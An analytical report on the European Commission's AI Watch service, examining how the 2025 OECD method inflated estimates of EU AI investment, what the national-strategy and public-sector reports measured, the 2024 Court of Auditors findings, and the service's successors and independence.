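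Higher coefficients account for nearly all of the €241 billion gap between the 2025 results and AI Watch's 2020 estimate of €16 billion. Both cover the same 27 countries and the same categories, so coverage does not explain the gap, and growth in general spending explains little of it. Dividing the 2025 results by their coefficients gives underlying spending of about €2.6 trillion, compared with €1.95 trillion in the 2018 data, which included the UK. Even if this spending had risen by half since 2020, through real growth or changes in the data, AI Watch's estimate would have increased by only €8 billion, about 3% of the gap.

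Some of the increase in the coefficients could reflect real growth in AI. The OECD paper allows a check on this for two categories that together make up half of its total, because it gives their growth since 2019 under a single method. The 2019 figures below are approximate, calculated from the published shares and growth rates.

| Category | AI Watch, 2019 | 2025 method, 2019 | 2025 method, 2023 |
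|---|---|---|---|
| Data and equipment (including software) | €2.7 billion | €40 billion | €95 billion |
| R&D | €3.9 billion | €30 billion | €33 billion |

For the same year and countries, the 2025 method gives figures higher than the earlier method's, about 15 times as high for investment in data and equipment and almost eight times as high for R&D. Between 2019 and 2023, measured investment in data and equipment grew to 2.4 times its initial level, while R&D investment grew by 13%. The change of method therefore raised both figures much more than growth did.

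The effect of the coefficients is clearest in data and equipment. Total spending in this category rose from about €350 billion in 2020 to about €440 billion in 2023, while the coefficient rose from 1.31% to an average of about 22%. With AI Watch's 1.31% coefficient, estimated AI investment in this category in 2023 would have been less than €6 billion instead of €95 billion.

AI Watch had identified AI patents by searching patent titles and descriptions for keywords, and compared them with ICT patents worldwide. Fonteneau and colleagues used a newer OECD method that combines keywords with patent classification codes, and calculated a separate ratio for each country. They defined AI patents and ICT patents independently, so a country can have more AI patents than ICT patents. Lithuania's ratio was 133%, so they attributed €1.7 billion of AI investment to a software budget of €1.3 billion. Romania,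 Slovakia and Slovenia had no AI patents in the data, so their estimated AI spending on software and equipment was zero.

The pay of ICT specialists is the largest category, at 39% of the €257 billion. Its average coefficient rose from about 1% in AI Watch's last report to 16%. AI Watch had estimated the number of AI specialists from graduates of specialised AI programmes, whereas Fonteneau and colleagues used the AI Watch Index's figure for university places in programmes with any type of AI content. A student who took a single AI module could therefore count as a future AI specialist. By this measure, 57% of Romania's ICT specialists worked on AI, compared with 9% of France's.

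### The OECD's checks and stated limits

In one of two tests of their results, Fonteneau and colleagues replaced some of the coefficients with averages of two measures, such as a country's patent ratio and its share of AI specialists. The EU total fell by 6%, to €242 billion. France's estimate fell from €44 billion to €37 billion, and Romania's rose from €3.8 billion to €6.7 billion. However, they did not change the coefficients for ICT specialists, R&D or academic teachers, which together account for more than half of the total. The small overall change is therefore weak evidence that the total is right.

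The other test multiplied each coefficient by one plus or minus its standard deviation across countries, which gave the range of €220–294 billion. For the ratio of AI to ICT patents, the standard deviation is about 0.27, so the coefficients changed by roughly a quarter. But the average ratio is only 0.28, so the variation between countries is about as large as the average. A test that reflected this variation would have produced a much wider range. Neither test checked whether coefficients of AI Watch's size might be closer to the truth.

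Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge many of the paper's weaknesses. They describe their results as broad estimates and accept that AI's share of patents may not match its share of spending. They filled gaps in the data, for instance by using data from Austria and Sweden to estimate how German spending on computer hardware was divided between the public and private sectors. To estimate the number of university programmes, they assumed 200 courses per institution. They left out investment in energy, and their method does not capture imported ICT services well. On its *Measuring AI investment* page, the OECD calls the methodology experimental and says it plans updates for 2024 and 2025.

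Comparisons between regions changed less than the totals. For R&D, data and equipment, the 2025 paper puts US investment in 2023 at €314 billion, 2.4 times the EU's €129 billion. AI Watch had found a ratio of about two for 2020, using slightly different categories. The similar ratios only modestly support either estimate, because both used patents, and patent practices differ between the US and Europe.

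Official statistics may eventually provide a better measure. In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted new national accounting rules that include AI as a type of asset for the first time. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates under these rules by 2029–2030.

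## Surveys of governments, the end of AI Watch and its successors (2020–2026)

Between 2020 and 2022, AI Watch also published three reports on national AI strategies and two on AI in public services. They recorded which countries had strategies and collected many examples of AI in government, but did not measure whether the strategies worked or how common such uses were. AI Watch ended in 2022. In 2024, the EU's auditors found that the Commission still had no proper system for monitoring AI investment.

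### Three reports on national strategies

*National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (Van Roy, 2020) described the AI policies of all 28 member states, including the UK, as of 25 February 2020. It drew on the strategies, national contact points and a new policy database that the Commission ran with the OECD. Government representatives commented on the text and suggested amendments.

Van Roy sorted the policies into five areas. The table illustrates each with measures from the entry on Estonia. The Estonian government published its strategy in July 2019 and expected to invest at least €10 million in 2019–2021.

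| Policy area | What it covers | Examples from Estonia |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Education, retraining, forecasts of the skills employers will need | A master's programme in data science and AI at the University of Tartu |
| From the lab to the market | Research, support for innovation, testing | Innovation vouchers for companies; test environments for AI in the public sector |
| Networking | Partnerships, attracting foreign experts, promoting AI | Free text-analysis software for all state authorities, from the company Texta |
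| Regulation | Ethics, legislation, technical standards | Changes to the law to make AI easier to develop and use; a self-assessment questionnaire for developers |
| Infrastructure | Data, computing, telecommunications | Chief data officers in ministries; access to European supercomputers |

Estonia's entry lists finished and planned measures together. For instance, Texta had already agreed to provide its software, while the government was still drafting the changes to the law. Some entries described no official policy. Belgium had no national strategy, but its entry was longer than Estonia's because Van Roy summarised the recommendations of a coalition of experts, including investment of at least €80 million a year.

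The second edition of *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (Van Roy, Rossetti and colleagues, 2021) kept the five areas and added Norway and Switzerland, a comparison of the countries' approaches, and a section on climate change and COVID-19. The third edition (Jorge Ricart, Van Roy and colleagues, 2022) dropped the country entries and the five areas, and instead compared the countries under four headings from the 2021 review of the Coordinated Plan.

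| Edition | Strategies published | The OECD's part | Governments' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16 of 28 member states | Shared policy database | Feedback and amendments |
| 2021 | 20 of 27, plus Norway | Joint publisher; two of the four authors | Feedback, then "formal validation" |
| 2022 | 23 of 27, plus Norway | No authors | Comments on the complete draft |

These reports are a useful record of when governments acted, despite a few errors. For example, the first edition dated Sweden's strategy to May 2019, although the Coordinated Plan had already listed it in December 2018. The second edition corrected the date to May 2018.

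They also show that many governments were late. The Coordinated Plan had encouraged governments to have a strategy by mid-2019, but only 10 of the 28 did. In February 2020 Van Roy expected six countries that were still preparing their strategies to publish them that year, but only Bulgaria did. Belgium, Greece and Romania still had none two years later.

### Plans and results

Van Roy wanted later editions to use benchmarking indicators and to check how far governments had adopted the measures that the Coordinated Plan recommended. In the 2022 edition, Jorge Ricart and colleagues checked adoption by turning the text of the strategies into tables showing which countries had policies for each of the plan's goals. They concluded that the EU and its member states were "on the right track" to benefit from AI and to develop it in a trustworthy way.

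That conclusion rests on what governments had announced. Many of the counts combined existing measures with planned ones. For example, 21 countries had launched a separate data strategy or intended to. But the researchers counted existing and promised national AI research centres separately, and found that 12 countries had at least one and eight more had promised one. When reviewing the national plans for spending the EU's pandemic recovery money, they ignored general remarks about AI that had no action, budget or commitment attached.

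All the governments agreed that they should evaluate their strategies, but only Finland, France and Hungary had listed performance indicators. Without a target and a date, nobody can tell whether a policy to "support AI start-ups" has succeeded, so the researchers had little to check most governments' results against.

The 2021 edition contains one of the few comparisons between a target and an outcome. Finland had wanted 1% of its population to take *Elements of AI*, a free online course, and the course attracted more than 100,000 participants, which Van Roy and colleagues put at over 2% of the population. Even this figure doesn't measure what participants learned. Van Roy and colleagues acknowledged that drawing conclusions about the policies' economic and social effects would first require studying how each country carried them out.

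### AI in public services

*Overview of the use and impact of AI in public services* (Misuraca and van Noordt, 2020), the first survey of AI in government, came out in July 2020. The Joint Research Centre called it a "preliminary overview" on the web page announcing it, *Artificial Intelligence in public services* (2020). The survey reported growing interest in using AI to improve public services, make policy and communicate with citizens.

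*European landscape on the use of Artificial Intelligence by the Public Sector* (Tangi, van Noordt and colleagues, 2022) drew on national strategies' plans for the public sector, an inventory of AI use cases, and detailed case studies. It found that public administrations were using AI more, but unevenly. To overcome barriers, it recommended balancing public and private expertise, closer collaboration, better data governance and measures to reduce risk.

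Tangi and colleagues presented the second survey as a move from anecdotes towards systematic analysis of a large number of examples. Such a collection still cannot show how common AI is. Suppose an inventory lists 40 cases in one country and 10 in another. The first country may use more AI, or it may have more public bodies, publish more about its projects or have officials more willing to answer researchers' questions. To calculate the share of public bodies that use AI, researchers would have to survey a representative sample that includes bodies that do not use it.

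The same problem affects comparisons over time, since a list can grow because researchers have searched longer. An inventory also gives a small town's chatbot the same weight as a system that a national tax authority uses to check millions of returns. The finding that AI use was growing is plausible, but an inventory cannot show how fast. An inventory is more useful to an official looking for a similar project elsewhere, and the case studies could help explain why a project had worked or failed.

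The Commission continued to collect cases after AI Watch ended. Its *AI and blockchain in the European Public Sector* (2024) introduced Public Sector Tech Watch, an observatory with more than a thousand use cases. That total includes blockchain cases, which involve a technology for keeping shared digital records, so it is not directly comparable with an inventory of AI alone.

### The end of the service

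AI Watch's work ended in 2022, although in 2021 it had seemed likely to continue. In April 2021 the Commission's review of the Coordinated Plan confirmed AI Watch's monitoring role, and in the foreword to that year's strategy report, directors at the JRC and the OECD wrote that they intended to keep working together over the coming years. AI Watch published its last investment estimates in May 2022 and the second public-sector survey in June.

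On its *AI Watch* page, updated in May 2026, the Commission does not say why it stopped producing a regular report on national strategies while the plan behind them was still in force. It says only that the JRC's AI research has "broadened in scope" since AI Watch began and that the Scientific AI Hub is now the place to find it, which could explain a new name and website but not the end of the report.

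The dashboards are still online, with a warning that the data have "not been updated since 2020". In 2021, AI Watch released a new version of its dashboard on AI organisations, so the warning probably means the data end in 2020. Either way, the dashboards do not cover the rapid growth of generative AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

### The auditors' report

In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors published Special Report 08/2024 on the EU's AI policy. According to Pingen (2024), in *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*, the audit examined how the Commission coordinated the AI plans, helped companies bring AI to market, and supported AI research. It did not cover the AI Act itself.

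The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission's coordination with member states had only "limited effects", because the Commission lacked the necessary powers and information. It also had no proper system for monitoring how AI investments performed. The EU had increased its own spending on AI research, but this had not brought in significantly more private money, and EU-funded facilities such as testing centres had been slow to start.

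AI Watch had published three sets of investment estimates by then, but they could not answer this criticism, because totals calculated from national statistics and patents do not show which governments kept their promises or what a project achieved. The strategy reports did not answer it either. They listed, for example, Estonia's plan to invest at least €10 million over three years, Finland's €100 million for one business programme over four years, and Germany's increase in planned public investment from €3 billion to €5 billion. These sums cover different periods and kinds of spending, so adding them up would not show how much the member states were contributing to the EU's target.

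The auditors also cited estimates that the gap in AI investment between the US and the EU more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion. Their summary does not name the source, but the figures fit AI Watch's 2022 report, which covered the same years and put the EU €10.5 billion behind the US in 2020. If AI Watch was the source, the growth of the gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI Watch applied the same coefficients to both economies, and a rise in those coefficients would have widened the gap by itself.

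Even the Commission's own AI spending was in dispute. According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), the auditors concluded that the EU had underspent on AI by €600 million because of the delayed start of its Horizon Europe research programme in 2021. They also criticised the lack of an "accurate overview" of the AI projects it funded. In its published replies, the European Commission put EU funding for AI in 2021–2022 at more than €3 billion, well above the planned €1 billion a year. It reached this figure by labelling the use of AI across all parts of Horizon Europe and including the Digital Europe programme. The total therefore depends on how large a role AI must have in a project for its funding to count. AI Watch had faced the same kind of problem with company budgets.

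The Commission defended its record on monitoring by pointing out that AI Watch had followed the Coordinated Plan from the beginning, "in particular on the adoption of national AI strategies". That accurately described AI Watch's work on the plan, but adoption was the easiest part to monitor, and the auditors were asking about coordination and results. The Commission also counted the adoption of 23 national strategies, the same number AI Watch had reported in February 2022, as a success of the plan.

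The member states responded in November 2024 with the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024). Ministers agreed that the 2018 investment targets could no longer serve as a benchmark. They asked the Commission to set new ones with the member states and to revise the Coordinated Plan, but warned that binding targets for each country could distort investment. They also supported measurable performance targets for EU-funded projects, as long as these created no extra work for governments or the organisations receiving the money. Those conditions limit how much the monitoring can improve, because governments and funded organisations hold much of the missing information.

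### What replaced AI Watch

No single body took over all of AI Watch's work. In 2023 the Commission began developing a new framework to monitor how governments carried out their AI strategies, how much the public and private sectors invested in AI, and how widely AI was used. It planned to build on AI Watch's activities and work closely with the OECD, partly to reduce the reporting required of governments. It expected to use the results to coordinate policy with member states. The AI Office, a Commission department set up in February 2024, was to take a leading part in that coordination.

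The Commission and the OECD have since published work on two of these subjects. Their 2025 paper on AI investment reused AI Watch's formula. Their policy database grew from over 650 policies and strategies from more than 60 countries in 2021 to over 1,000 initiatives from 69 countries and territories, as well as the EU, by March 2025, according to OECD.AI's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021). A larger database helps officials find out what other countries are doing, but doesn't by itself show which initiatives governments have completed or what those initiatives achieved.

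The Joint Research Centre's Scientific AI Hub continues some of AI Watch's research and still uses part of its old website. The *About AI Watch* page, updated in March 2026, now describes the hub and lists its three aims: to track AI in areas such as science, healthcare and public administration, to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and to develop methods for adopting it responsibly. According to the centre's *AI uptake* page, the hub builds on AI Watch's "proven methodologies" to map AI organisations, investment and research, and follows education and innovation in more detail.

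The hub has a broader purpose than AI Watch, whose main task was to support one policy plan. Its researchers therefore have more freedom to study new subjects, but it is less clear who should report regularly on whether governments are keeping their commitments. The Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which aims to increase the use of AI, includes plans for another AI observatory.

### How independent AI Watch was

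AI Watch had promised an "independent assessment" of AI's effects, but the people whose policies its researchers described were involved at several stages.

The governments' role was the most open. Desruelle (2021), in *EC-OECD monitoring of AI developments*, told a webinar that countries had "validated" their own chapters and supplied comments or extra information. This probably made the reports more accurate, because officials know their own budgets and deadlines. But it is a poor way to find out that a programme has stalled, because the officials who could confirm this have a reason to leave it out. The harm was limited because the reports mostly described plans, but validation would have been a much bigger problem if AI Watch had gone on to judge results.

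DG CONNECT staff gave feedback on the 2022 strategy report during the design, the analysis and the final checks, and the researchers added items to their tables based on information from the Commission. The department therefore helped to shape a review of how well governments were following a plan it had helped to write. The three DG CONNECT officials who co-wrote the 2022 investment estimates also commented on the strategy report. In the estimates, Evas and colleagues measured progress towards the Commission's own target.

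AI Watch's researchers had a sound technical reason for changing how they estimated R&D, though the change looks awkward because it brought the EU closer to that target. The far higher total in the 2025 OECD paper shows that they had not chosen the most flattering figures available. They also published results that were unwelcome in Brussels, such as the EU's distant third place in the number of AI organisations.

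In 2022 AI Watch found the EU and its member states "on the right track", but in 2024 the auditors found that the EU had had "little success" in developing its AI ecosystem. The findings differ partly because AI Watch compared national policies with the goals of the Coordinated Plan, while the auditors examined how well the Commission had carried out its own policies. The auditors were also independent of the Commission and could ask whether its plan was working, whereas AI Watch took the plan's goals as its starting point.

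The JRC now describes the Scientific AI Hub's work as "independent" too, although the hub is also part of the Commission. Working with the OECD brings in researchers from outside the EU institutions, but most EU governments are OECD members and the Commission is a partner in the monitoring.
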